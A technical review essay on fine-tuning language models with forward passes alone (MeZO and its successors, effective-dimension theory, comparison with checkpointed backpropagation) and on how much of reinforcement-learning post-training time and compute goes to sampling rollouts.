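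A neural network's loss isn't convex, so a more realistic goal is to reach a point where the gradient is nearly zero. Xia and Yuan (2026), in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*, proved that to bring the gradient's length below a tolerance τ, some smooth functions require a number of evaluations proportional to M/τ², even with exact loss values. Gradient descent needs on the order of 1/τ² steps. The bound covers methods that use randomness, choose each test point based on earlier results and evaluate the same data repeatedly. A method can't avoid the bound by learning the useful directions once and reusing them, because on Xia and Yuan's functions it has to keep finding new ones.

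### Effective dimension

Language models are much easier to fine-tune than these bounds suggest. An adapter for an 8-billion-weight model usually has millions of weights. If the penalty were also in the millions, the zeroth-order run by Panchal and colleagues, which used 3.8 times as much computation as backpropagation, would have made almost no visible progress.

Equal curvature in every direction is the least realistic assumption. For a random direction z, the average of zᵀHz is the trace of H, which is the sum of the curvatures along all M principal directions. If 100 directions share the largest curvature and the rest are flat, the sum is 100 times that curvature, however many weights the model has. Moving sideways along the flat directions doesn't raise the loss.

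Malladi and colleagues measure this with the effective rank r, the trace of H divided by its largest curvature. In the two-weight example, H has the rows (2, 4) and (4, 72). Its curvatures are about 72.2 and 1.8, which add up to the trace, 74, so r is about 1.02 even though there are two weights. The 2017 paper by Salimans and colleagues illustrates the idea with a simple linear model in which every input, and so every weight, appears twice. Duplicating the inputs doesn't make the problem harder. It doubles both the trace and the largest curvature, so r stays the same.

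Malladi and colleagues proved that if r is small around the current weights and n is well below r, a zeroth-order step makes less progress than a gradient step by a factor on the order of r/n, which does not include M. Replacing M with r in the worst-case ratio gives roughly 2(r + n)/3, or about 67 for r = 100 and n = 1. Once n is larger than r, extra directions mostly waste computation.

*Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Peng, Tang and Jia, 2026) shows that this is about right. The result covers functions whose upward curvatures add up to at most E times the largest curvature allowed. Downward curvature doesn't count, since it can't make a step worse. If gradient descent needs on the order of T steps, a two-sided random method needs on the order of ET evaluations. When ET is no larger than M, no random method can do better by more than a constant factor.

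This saving requires randomness. A method with no random choices has to search for the few directions that matter, which takes about M evaluations per direction. With M = 1 billion and E = T = 100, it would need on the order of 100 billion evaluations, compared with 10,000 for the random method, ignoring constants. Fixing all the seeds in advance technically makes a method deterministic, and Peng and colleagues built a function on which such a run fails. This hardly matters in practice, because nobody chooses training data to make a particular seed fail.

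### Is the effective dimension really small?

The theorem covers a single step and needs an upper bound on the curvature throughout a region around the current weights. To extend it to a whole run, Malladi and colleagues also assume that the gradient stays large whenever the loss is well above its minimum, which rules out plateaus and poor local minima. They didn't measure r, because that takes too much computation for a large model. They infer that r is small because earlier studies of neural networks found a few large curvatures and the rest close to zero.

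With so many weights, curvatures close to zero may still add up. A billion directions, each with a millionth of the largest curvature, would add 1,000 to the effective rank.

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) provides some of the best-known evidence. In its experiments, only a short list of numbers was trained, and a fixed random projection spread them over all of a model's weights. For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 350 million weights, about 200 numbers were enough to reach 90% of the score of full fine-tuning on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. A larger dataset of question pairs took about 800. The 90% standard is lenient, because if full fine-tuning gets 85% on a yes-or-no task, 76.5% counts as success. Finding a good solution within 200 random directions also doesn't prove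 that the loss is flat in the others. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) mentions a more extreme result, in which a model learned math reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 numbers.

Evolution strategies offer a more direct test because their updates do move a model far sideways. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that about 30 copies are enough for models with billions of weights because a small set of sharply curved directions accounts for most of the improvement. Dailey and colleagues measured the effect of the number of copies at several points in the Sudoku run. The average improvement per update rose with more copies and leveled off at about 30. In their formula, sideways movement reduces the improvement by an amount proportional to the trace divided by the number of copies, so by 30 copies the reduction had become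 small. This held for one step size on one puzzle task. Larger steps would increase the reduction and could make more copies worthwhile.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) disagrees, calling direct evolution strategies "ineffective and unstable" at this scale. It argues that nearly all perturbations are almost perpendicular to the best direction, and that repeated updates move the model far from its pretrained weights. The first claim is correct, but it doesn't show that the method is ineffective, because the loss may hardly change along those other directions. The drift is a better reason for concern, because weight changes that barely affect the loss on Sudoku may still affect the model's other abilities.

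*Hyper-ES* instead searches a small space built from known descent directions. Liu and colleagues also recommend searching a subspace, and show that the estimate recovers only the part of the gradient that lies in that subspace. A random subspace of 1,000 directions in a billion-weight model would contain about a millionth of the gradient's squared length, so the reduction in noise helps little unless the subspace includes directions that matter for the task.

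### Why pretraining is harder

Malladi and colleagues assume that the model has already trained for many steps on a task close to the new one. Pretraining provides this training, which a model with random weights lacks, and a suitable prompt makes the new task look like predicting ordinary text.

Aghajanyan and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured how many directions fine-tuning required after every 10,000 updates. The number fell steadily over 200,000 updates on all six tasks they tested. This suggests that pretraining produces much of the favorable geometry, though the evidence is indirect because they measured the dimensions of later tasks rather than of pretraining itself.

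MeZO's small training record is another reason to expect difficulty. A seed and 20,000 two-byte slopes determine the whole change to the model, so the model can have learned at most about 40 KB of information from the run. At the same rate, a billion-weight model would take at least 62 million pairs of losses to learn one bit per weight. The real number is probably far higher, since most of each measured slope is noise.

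*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* reports that pretraining needed large populations, and describes methods that use a single pair of losses per update as unsuitable for it. By the formulas above, a small population needs no more total computation than a large one, but it requires many more, much shorter steps. Those steps must happen one after another, and in a model that stores its weights as 8-bit integers, very short steps can round to zero.

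## How well does fine-tuning with forward passes alone work?

Forward passes alone can adapt models with tens of billions of weights to simple classification and question-answering tasks. The resulting models usually score a few points lower than models tuned with backpropagation, and much lower on some tasks, even though training takes many more steps. But training needs little more memory than running the model, and software released in 2026 makes each training step almost as fast as ordinary inference.

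### MeZO

Most current methods start from MeZO, which Malladi and colleagues introduced in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*. *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Li and Ding, 2026) found public code for 22 later methods, 18 of which build directly or indirectly on MeZO's code. At each step, MeZO generates a random direction z from a seed and measures the loss on one batch twice, with the weights shifted by εz and by −εz. The difference between the two losses, divided by 2ε, estimates the slope along z, and MeZO moves the weights against that slope by an amount proportional to it. With ε = 0.001, losses of 0.702 and 0.700 give a slope of 1. At a learning rate of 0.0000005, the size of each weight's change is then 0.0000005 times the size of its entry in z.

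Malladi and colleagues tested MeZO on RoBERTa-large, which has 350 million weights, and on Meta's OPT language models with 13, 30 and 66 billion weights. Each OPT task had 1,000 training examples. MeZO took 20,000 steps on OPT, compared with 625 for ordinary fine-tuning with Adam, and 100,000 on RoBERTa-large, compared with 1,000.

With the 13-billion-weight OPT model, the best of three MeZO versions came within one percentage point of Adam, or beat it, on seven of 11 tasks. On SST-2, where the model judges whether a sentence from a movie review is positive, MeZO scored 91.4% and Adam 92.0%. On the other four tasks, MeZO trailed by 3 to 14 points.

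The seven near ties are weaker evidence than they look. On two of those tasks, Adam made the model less accurate than it was before fine-tuning, so the baseline was poor. Later papers also got higher accuracy from backpropagation on the same model. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, MeZO and Adam tied at 70.8% in the 2023 experiments. *Powering Up Zeroth-Order Training via Subspace Gradient Orthogonalization* (Lang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.9% for Adam.

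Malladi and colleagues give no backpropagation results for the two largest models. MeZO raised the 66-billion-weight model's accuracy on SST-2 from 57.5% to 93.6%, but its accuracy on RTE fell from 67.2% to 66.4%.

MeZO used no more memory than inference, while Adam used up to 12 times as much. On one 80 GB GPU, MeZO could train a model with 30 billion weights, compared with 2.7 billion for Adam. Malladi and colleagues also report that MeZO needed half as many GPU-hours for the 30-billion-weight model. It took 32 times as many steps, but each step was 7.74 times as fast and ran on an eighth as many GPUs, so each used about 1/62 of the GPU time. Two forward passes still take two thirds of the arithmetic of a backpropagation step on the same batch, so most of the saving per step must be due to the backpropagation program running inefficiently. Malladi and colleagues caution that the speed advantage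 depends heavily on the implementation.

MeZO can also train directly on a score that has no useful gradient, such as accuracy. On SST-2 this worked nearly as well as training on the loss (92.7% against 93.3%). On TREC, where the task is to sort questions by type, it reached only 68.6%, against 94.3% when training on the loss. Small weight changes rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one, so accuracy on a batch probably gives a much coarser signal than the loss.

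### The dependence on prompts

MeZO depends on prompts that turn classification into text completion. For example, a program can add "It was" to the end of a movie review and compare the probabilities that the model gives to "great" and "terrible". The pretrained model already tends to give the fitting word a higher probability, so training only has to strengthen that tendency.

Backpropagation doesn't need such prompts. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights, on three tasks with and without them, using MeZO and three later zeroth-order methods. Without the prompts, most of the methods lost a lot of accuracy, and their ranking changed. Part of MeZO's success therefore comes from choosing tasks that the model can almost do already. The standard benchmarks provide little evidence about whether forward passes alone could teach a model a task that it can't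 already partly do.

### Getting more from each forward pass

Later methods try to reduce the noise in MeZO's estimate, and they differ in what they change.

LoZO, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025, builds a low-rank direction for each weight matrix by multiplying a tall, thin random matrix by a short, wide one, much as a low-rank adapter does. At rank 2, a direction for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 16,384 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoZO also keeps one of the two factors fixed for many steps, so the updates in that period stay in the same small subspace. In Lang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, LoZO scored 89.0 on SQuAD, a test of answering questions from a passage, compared with 86.7 for MeZO, but it scored about eight points lower than MeZO on RTE.

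Sparse MeZO perturbs and updates only selected weights. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, this raised Llama 3's accuracy from 76.7% to 80.5%. However, selecting the weights takes time. A run on SST-2 took 9 hours 8 minutes, compared with 4 hours 52 minutes for MeZO.

Variance reduction instead corrects the estimate from each batch. MeZO-SVRG periodically estimates the gradient on the full training set at a saved copy of the weights, then uses this reference in later steps to cancel some of the noise from the choice of examples. Panchal and colleagues cite accuracy gains of up to 20% over MeZO. However, storing the saved copy doubles memory use throughout training, which loses much of the memory saving that is the reason for using the method.

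MeZO tests one direction on all the examples in a batch, while *GRZO* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a different direction on each example. GRZO draws one random matrix per layer and randomly flips the signs of its rows and columns for each example. It does this by flipping signs in the layer's input and output, so it doesn't need a separate copy of the weights for each example. It then divides each example's loss difference by the standard deviation across the batch, an idea borrowed from the reinforcement learning method GRPO.

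How much this helps depends on how similar the examples are. If c is the average cosine between their gradients, a batch of B examples gives about cB + (1 − c) directions. Sixteen examples give 16 directions if their gradients are identical, but 2.5 if c = 0.1. On RTE, Llama 3 reached 81.6% accuracy with GRZO, compared with 74.4% with MeZO. GRZO used 0.5% more memory than inference, and each step took 23% longer than MeZO's. The step still counts as two forward passes, but every layer needs a second matrix product for the perturbation, which roughly doubles the arithmetic. Training became unstable with eight examples per batch and failed with four.

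Lang and colleagues' ZO-Muon adapts Muon, a recent optimizer for backpropagation. Any gradient matrix is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths, and Muon gives them all the same strength so that a few don't dominate the update. With a noisy zeroth-order estimate, equalizing the strengths also amplifies the noise, and applying Muon directly to MeZO made the results worse. Before equalizing, ZO-Muon therefore restricts the perturbations of each matrix to a random subspace of 64 or 128 dimensions and averages over several directions, usually four for language models. On an OPT model with 1.3 billion weights, it reached 90% accuracy on SST-2 with 24.7% of the forward passes MeZO needed.

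Lang and colleagues justify the subspace by showing that fine-tuning gradients have low rank, meaning a few patterns make up nearly all of the gradient. But their proof that the projection loses nothing requires a subspace computed from the true gradient. A random subspace misses most of the gradient, whatever the gradient's rank, so low rank can't fully explain why the method works.

A program can also learn which directions to try. Parfenov, Evseev and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Order Optimization for LLM Fine-Tuning via Learnable Direction Sampling*, keep a running guess at a good direction and sample five variations of it. They update the weights along the variation with the lowest loss and shift the guess towards those that did well. With the same number of forward passes, this raised SST-2 accuracy from 85.4% to 91.6% for an adapter on the 1.3-billion-weight OPT model. When they trained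 all the weights, accuracy rose only from 92.8% to 93.5%, and the guess takes up as much memory as the weights.

The theory gives a convergence bound that doesn't include the number of weights. But the bound assumes that the first guess already points along the true gradient, and finding that direction is the hard part. The experiments cover one easy task and two fairly small models, so they don't show that learning directions overcomes the problem of size.

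### The remaining gap to backpropagation

The table gives scores for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The GRZO scores come from Tan and colleagues and the rest from Lang and colleagues. CB is similar to RTE but harder, with three possible answers. In WiC, the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. SQuAD scores measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

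| Task | MeZO | LoZO | Sparse MeZO | GRZO | ZO-Muon | Adapter, backpropagation | All weights, backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 92.1 | 93.4 | 94.3 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| RTE | 74.4 | 66.8 | 69.7 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 92.0 |
| CB | 69.6 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 69.6 | 73.2 | 92.0 |
| BoolQ | 76.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 81.4 | 82.9 | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| WiC | 57.8 | 55.8 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 65.2 | 70.7 | 72.6 |
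| SQuAD | 86.7 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 86.2 | 88.2 | 89.4 | 90.4 |

On average, ZO-Muon scores 80.2, compared with 76.3 for MeZO, 82.6 for the adapter and 88.3 for full backpropagation. It closes about 60% of MeZO's gap to the adapter and a third of the gap to full backpropagation. The gap is small on SST-2, which most of these papers use for their main results, and large on CB and RTE.

The gap with backpropagation was wider when Lang and colleagues fine-tuned a large image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. ZO-Muon reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 47.3% for MeZO and 91.7% for backpropagation.

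Combining the methods helps only sometimes. Tan and colleagues added sparse, low-rank and 8-bit perturbations to GRZO and tested each combination on five tasks. Eight of the 15 results were better than plain GRZO's. The sparse version raised accuracy on BoolQ from 81.4% to 85.1% but lowered the score on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, from 65.0 to 59.3.

The difference in training time is larger than the difference in accuracy. In the SST-2 runs, training an adapter with backpropagation took 14 minutes on two GPUs, while ZO-Muon took 3 hours 57 minutes on one. ZO-Muon therefore used about 8.5 times as much GPU time, and its accuracy was slightly lower.

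Backpropagation's advantage is even larger in arithmetic than in GPU time. Each zeroth-order run used 40,000 forward passes, or 80,000N operations for every token in a batch. Full backpropagation took 625 steps at 6N operations per token, or 3,750N. With equal batch sizes, the zeroth-order methods needed about 21 times as much arithmetic. ZO-Muon used only 2.7 times as much GPU time as full backpropagation, which ran on four GPUs and probably spent much of its time moving data instead of calculating.

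### Training through a serving engine

MeZO's program also wastes time by writing all the weights four times in every step, twice to perturb them, once to restore them and once to update them. LoZO's published program does the same, and on Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion weights, it moves 1,093 GB of weight data per step. Li and Ding's system, Infer-ZO, reduces this to 1.35 GB.

Infer-ZO relies on low-rank directions having the same form as a low-rank adapter. Companies often serve many customized versions of one model, so serving engines (the programs that run models for users) can already apply a different adapter to each request in a batch. Infer-ZO sends the two perturbations to vLLM, a widely used serving engine, as two requests with different adapters. The optimizer then computes the slope from the two losses that vLLM returns.

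The next step has to include the updates so far. If each direction is UVᵀ, where V stays fixed for 50 steps and U changes every step, the sum of the updates is also a matrix times Vᵀ, so the program only needs to add up the left-hand factors. It attaches this sum to the next pair of requests along with the new perturbation. When V changes, the program can merge the finished adapter into the base weights, or keep it separate and leave the base weights unchanged. If V changes every 500 steps, a run of 20,000 steps at rank 2 produces 40 such adapters, with a combined rank of 80.

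A complete training step on Qwen3-14B took 92.99 milliseconds. The same requests without perturbations or updates took 91.93 milliseconds, so training added 1.16% to the time. Across 15 models with 350 million to 32 billion weights, the overhead ranged from 1.6% to 10.2% and was smallest for the largest models.

The steps ran 2.1 to 9.9 times as fast as those of LoZO's published program. On Qwen3-14B, the time per step fell from 911 to 98 milliseconds. About half of the final speedup came from skipping padding, the empty tokens that make all the texts in a batch equally long. On BoolQ, Qwen3-14B ran only 3.5 times as fast.

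The faster program, Infer-ZO, learned about as well as LoZO. After 20,000 steps on SST-2 with the 1.3-billion-weight OPT model, average accuracy was 91.4% with Infer-ZO and 91.1% with LoZO. Training also worked with the frozen weights in an 8-bit format. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the step time from 64 to 47 milliseconds, with nearly the same accuracy after 1,000 steps.

Because the base weights stay fixed, training can run on the same engine that serves ordinary users. In 31 mixed batches on Qwen3-8B, users' outputs and training losses were exactly the same as when each ran alone. Li and Ding then compared two background workloads, one that only processed text through adapters and one that also trained. Adding the training updates reduced the throughput of users' requests by about 1% and of the background work by 2% to 3%. Both background workloads were heavy, so the 1% doesn't include any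 slowdown from the background processing itself. Li and Ding don't report how fast the engine served users with no background work.

They suggest a service could run a small share of live requests with perturbed weights and use users' feedback as the score, but they have not tried it.

Infer-ZO makes each step faster but doesn't reduce the number of steps. At 59.5 milliseconds each, 20,000 steps on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights take about 20 minutes on one recent GPU, compared with 2.7 hours for LoZO's program. But backpropagation would also benefit from removing padding and using the GPU well. If an adapter step with checkpointing ran at the same speed per operation, it would take about 90 milliseconds, and 625 of them would take about a minute. Infer-ZO has removed nearly all the overhead around the forward passes, so any further large speedup has to come from using fewer passes or making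 inference itself faster.

### Would backpropagation with checkpointing do better?

The strongest objection to these methods is that checkpointing could shrink their main advantage, lower memory use. Malladi and colleagues compared MeZO with backpropagation that stored all its activations, and left checkpointing for future work. In their measurements, prefix tuning took six times as much memory as inference, even though it trains only a small number of added values and so needs almost no memory for gradients and optimizer averages. Most of the excess must have been activations, which checkpointing reduces.

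In *The Cost of Avoiding Backpropagation*, Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) compared backpropagation with checkpointing to zeroth-order training and to methods that carry derivatives forward. Backpropagation with checkpointing reached 4.5% to 31.1% higher accuracy, converged 21.4% to 34.8% faster and needed 3.2 to 3.8 times less computation, at what they call comparable memory use. They also designed two ways to reduce the noise in the competing methods, which raised accuracy by 7.5% to 14.0%, but those methods still performed worse than backpropagation with checkpointing.

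The 2026 revision covers 16 methods, five text tasks and two tasks with questions about images, using models with 110 million to 13 billion weights. By default, Panchal and colleagues trained rank-1 adapters on top of frozen 4-bit weights, so that the methods without backpropagation had as few weights to train as possible. They repeated each experiment three times.

Checkpointing can use much more memory than zeroth-order training, though the two have been called "comparable." In fine-tuning Llama 3.1 to sort news stories, checkpointing used almost twice as much. The 4-bit weights took about 4 GB in both cases, and the rest took nearly 8 GB with checkpointing and about 2 GB without backpropagation. With 16-bit weights, which take 16 GB, the same difference would mean that checkpointing used only about a third more memory in total. The advantage of forward-only methods grows with deeper models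 and longer texts. In theory, the number of layers whose activations checkpointing must keep in memory grows with the square root of the depth. For a 64-layer model, that is about eight layers, while a forward pass needs activation memory for only one.

The comparison of computation is also open to criticism. The 3.8-fold figure comes from sorting news stories with a plain zeroth-order method. Panchal and colleagues list MeZO, with its prompts, as a separate method, and zeroth-order training needs prompts to work well. But Lang and colleagues compared stronger zeroth-order methods on tasks that suit them, and backpropagation still used clearly less computation and was usually more accurate, so the core of the objection holds.

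In a 2026 position paper, Liu and colleagues argue that zeroth-order methods are underexplored rather than inherently unable to scale. They attribute most of the poor results to researchers perturbing every weight independently and concentrating on better estimators. Of ten recent papers they examined, only one fully weighed the reduction in noise against the extra forward passes it required. None included a comparison with exact derivatives along the same random directions, which would show whether a failure comes from the loss differences or from the task.

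They recommend searching in subspaces and building training systems around forward passes. When several chips each hold some of a model's layers, for example, backpropagation leaves chips idle while they wait for gradients to come back. Forward passes can follow one another without such gaps.

The evidence since then supports the argument about systems more than the one about algorithms. Liu and colleagues called for zeroth-order training built on inference engines such as vLLM, and Infer-ZO shows that this can make steps several times faster. ZO-Muon, partly by the same researchers, shows that subspaces can also help. But a fourfold reduction in forward passes on an easy task doesn't offset a 21-fold difference in arithmetic, and the reply offers no method that matches backpropagation on both accuracy and computation.

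Panchal and colleagues are right that training an adapter using backpropagation with checkpointing is the better choice when the hardware can run it and has enough memory. Zeroth-order fine-tuning makes more sense when there is only just enough memory for inference, or when a serving engine has spare capacity but no backward pass. Even then, it is a good choice mainly for tasks that a prompt can bring close to what the model already does.

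## How much of reinforcement learning is sampling?

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes only forward passes. It accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic if training uses every attempt, and more if training discards some. In systems measured in 2025 and 2026, generation took from about 60% to more than 95% of the time. The update still needs backpropagation, but a separate, smaller group of machines can run it.

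### One GRPO update

Many open models learn to reason with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or with a variant of it. One update has five steps:

1. The samplers, which are ordinary inference programs, generate a group of rollouts for each question. This is inference.
2. A program scores each rollout, for example by comparing its answer with the known one or by running tests on its code. If another language model acts as the judge, this is inference too.
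3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage. This takes a handful of operations.
4. The trainer runs the rollouts through the model forward and backward, then changes the weights. No other step needs a backward pass.
5. The trainer sends the new weights to the samplers.

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The trainer raises the probability of every token in the correct rollouts and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, even those in a bad step of a correct rollout.

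The trainer uses the backward pass to compute the slope of each sampled rollout's log-probability with respect to the weights, which it needs to get a gradient from scores. The model's expected score is the sum, over all possible rollouts, of each one's probability times its score. Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the scores. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so the slope of the expected score is the average, over sampled rollouts, of the score times the slope of the rollout's log-probability. A few rollouts are enough to estimate this average. The estimate is called a policy gradient, and the trainer doesn't need to differentiate the scoring program to compute it.

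Evolution strategies use the same identity but sample weights instead of tokens. The log-probability of a Gaussian direction z has a simple slope, z/ε, but a token's log-probability depends on every layer of the network, so computing its slope for billions of weights takes backpropagation.

An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict the average score. GRPO instead averages the scores of the answers sampled for each question, which saves memory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people often run GRPO with far more samples per question, so the change moves work from training to sampling. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised the score of a model with 7 billion weights from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

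### Counting the arithmetic

For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes about 6N. If the trainer uses every rollout, sampling is about a quarter of the total compute. If it keeps only a fraction f of the tokens, sampling's share is 2/(2 + 6f), which is about 73% when it keeps one rollout in eight.

Some systems also recompute every token's probability on the trainer before the update, which adds another forward pass of 2N. If every rollout is used for training, forward passes outside the training step then make up 40% of the arithmetic, and sampling accounts for half of that 40%.

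There is good reason to discard a group of rollouts that all get the same score, because every advantage is then zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With 16 rollouts per question, this almost never happens for a question that the model answers correctly half the time, but it happens 85% of the time for one that it answers correctly 99% of the time. Getting one useful group for the easier question would take nearly seven groups on average, and sampling would then make up 69% of the arithmetic.

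A trainer can also discard rollouts within a useful group. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates large groups and trains on the subset whose scores vary most. With pass/fail scores, that subset has equal numbers of right and wrong answers if the group contains enough of both. On models with 3 to 7 billion weights, the method reached plain GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast.

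### Why sampling takes most of the time

A sampler produces tokens one after another, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights from memory. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 16 GB, which takes about 5 milliseconds to read at 3 terabytes per second. At 500 trillion operations per second, the 16 billion operations for one token take only 0.03 milliseconds, so the chip spends more than 99% of its time waiting for memory.

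Generating many rollouts at once speeds up sampling because one reading of the weights serves all of them. Xu and colleagues found that going from 8 to 512 rollouts per GPU made generation 21 times as fast per token. But the chip must also read each rollout's stored results for earlier tokens separately, and these grow as the rollout gets longer. The trainer avoids this problem because it already has the complete rollout, so it can process thousands of tokens with one reading of the weights.

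In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model that could already reason, on math problems. A step took 185 seconds on average, including 134 for generating tokens, 18 for recomputing their probabilities and 31 for training. Recomputing the probabilities takes about as much arithmetic as generating the tokens, but it took less than a seventh as long.

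Sampling took 72% of the time in that run and 66% in a second run that started from the base model. Other measurements vary:

- *RollPacker* (2025) reports about 70% for a model with 14 billion weights and rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens. Training took 21% to 23% and scoring most of the rest.
- *History Rhymes* (2025) gives 91% for a math model and 84% for a coding model at the same maximum length, and over 95% at 32,000 tokens or more.
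- *EfficientRollout* (2026) found 58% to 71% over the first 20 steps of training a model with 7 billion weights.
- In *TAILROLL* (2026), sampling took 1,946 seconds of a 3,135-second step, or 62%, for a model with 14 billion weights.

These papers all propose ways to speed up sampling, so they may use workloads where it is especially slow. Their hardware and software also differ, but sampling took up most of the time in every paper.

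Part of that time is wasted waiting for the longest rollouts. In *EfficientRollout*'s example, 99% of the rollouts finished within 30 seconds, but the whole batch took 88 seconds. If the trainer has to wait for the complete batch, most of the hardware is nearly idle for the last 58 seconds.

Better software lowers sampling's share of the time each training step takes. Iso and colleagues used speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. This doesn't change the probabilities of the rollouts. In the run that started from the base model, it cut generation from 100 to 57 seconds per step and sampling's share from 66% to 53%. A cruder way of proposing tokens, based on repeated phrases, made generation 40% slower because checking the proposals took more time than it saved.

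### Sampling and updating on separate machines

Sampling mostly needs fast memory, while training mostly needs fast arithmetic. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) describes systems that therefore run the two on separate pools of machines. The pools work at the same time, so the samplers use weights that are slightly out of date. Engineers call this staleness and measure it by how many updates the samplers' weights are behind.

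In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), the company Prime Intellect split the work between machines that had no fast connection. It started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Volunteers around the world ran the samplers on whatever hardware they had, and one trusted cluster ran GRPO. Each round used 16 rollouts for each of 256 math and coding questions, or 4,096 in all.

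Sending out 62 GB of new weights took 14 minutes on average. Collecting enough checked rollouts took another 22 to 29 minutes, depending on their length. The trainer needed 21 or 22 minutes per round, so the weights that produced a batch were about two rounds old by the time it arrived. In earlier tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, a delay of up to four rounds did not slow learning.

The volunteers had a reason to cheat, since a smaller model would generate rollouts with less computation. The sampling program therefore recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's activations every 32 tokens, which slowed sampling by about 1%. A checker with the right weights could process a finished rollout in one pass and compare the fingerprints, up to 100 times as fast as generating the rollout.

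Jaghouar and colleagues put the samplers' computation at about 4.5 times the trainer's. If they counted operations, the samplers must have generated at least 13 tokens for every token used in training, since 4.5 × 6N / 2N = 13.5. The paper doesn't report discarding such a large share of tokens. They may instead have counted the machines' capacity, much of which goes unused while the machines wait for data from memory.

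The run is stronger evidence that the system works than that the training improves the model. The score on AIME 2024, a 30-question math contest, rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, a gain of less than one question. A coding benchmark rose from 66.1% to 67.8%, and a test of following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the large amount of reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already been through.

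Its successor is larger but less distributed. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion weights, 12 billion of them active for each token. They used one cluster, with 16 nodes (servers with eight GPUs each) for training and 44 for sampling. The samplers loaded new weights mid-rollout, so one rollout could come from several versions of the model. The system discarded rollouts that spanned more than eight versions. A step took about 1,500 seconds, and more than twice as long when the samplers didn't switch weights mid-rollout.

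INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0% on AIME 2025, while GLM-4.5-Air, which another company had trained from the same base model, scored 82.0%. The difference isn't all due to reinforcement learning, because Senghaas and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on a large set of answers from other models. But INTELLECT-3's benchmark scores generally rose during reinforcement learning and had not leveled off by the end.

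Other teams divide their hardware in similar proportions. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models, gives figures for two model sizes, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller setup. Iso and colleagues also tested a split version of their system.

| Run | Training hardware | Sampling hardware | Sampling's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3, 106 billion weights | 16 nodes | 44 nodes | 73% |
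| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 8 nodes | 20 nodes | 71% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | 2 nodes | 7 nodes | 78% |
| Iso and colleagues, 8 billion weights | 4 nodes | 12 nodes | 75% |
| Instella-MoE | 8 GPUs | 16 GPUs | 67% |

The table probably understates sampling's share of useful machine time. In a typical *Olmo 3* run, the trainer was busy for only 125 seconds of each 1,000-second step. The 32-billion-weight model's trainer spent 75% of its time waiting for rollouts. *Olmo 3* estimates that sampling used about 14 times as much compute as training for the smaller model and five times as much for the larger. The second estimate looks low, because 20 sampling nodes and 8 training nodes that are busy a quarter of the time give a ratio of 10.

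### Stale weights and slow links

The policy gradient is calculated for rollouts from the current model, so using old rollouts makes it inaccurate. Trainers correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its original one, and GRPO also limits that ratio. In INTELLECT-2, a token in a good rollout stopped contributing to weight updates once it had become 1.2 times as probable as it was originally.

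The original method has no such upper limit for tokens in bad rollouts, so a ratio of 100 can produce an enormous update. Jaghouar and colleagues traced many of their training failures to these updates and capped the ratio at 4. Senghaas and colleagues ignored any token with a ratio outside the range from 0.5 to 5. They needed this filter even when the samplers and the trainer had identical weights, because the two programs round numbers differently and can give noticeably different probabilities. Without a correction, some runs crashed after several days.

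The speed of the connection between the machines is also a limit. According to *AuroraRL* (2026), sending 16 GB of weights takes 1.3 seconds inside a computing cluster and 128 seconds over a 1-gigabit link. Generating the next batch took 45 seconds in its example, so samplers on the slower link would fall further behind with each batch.

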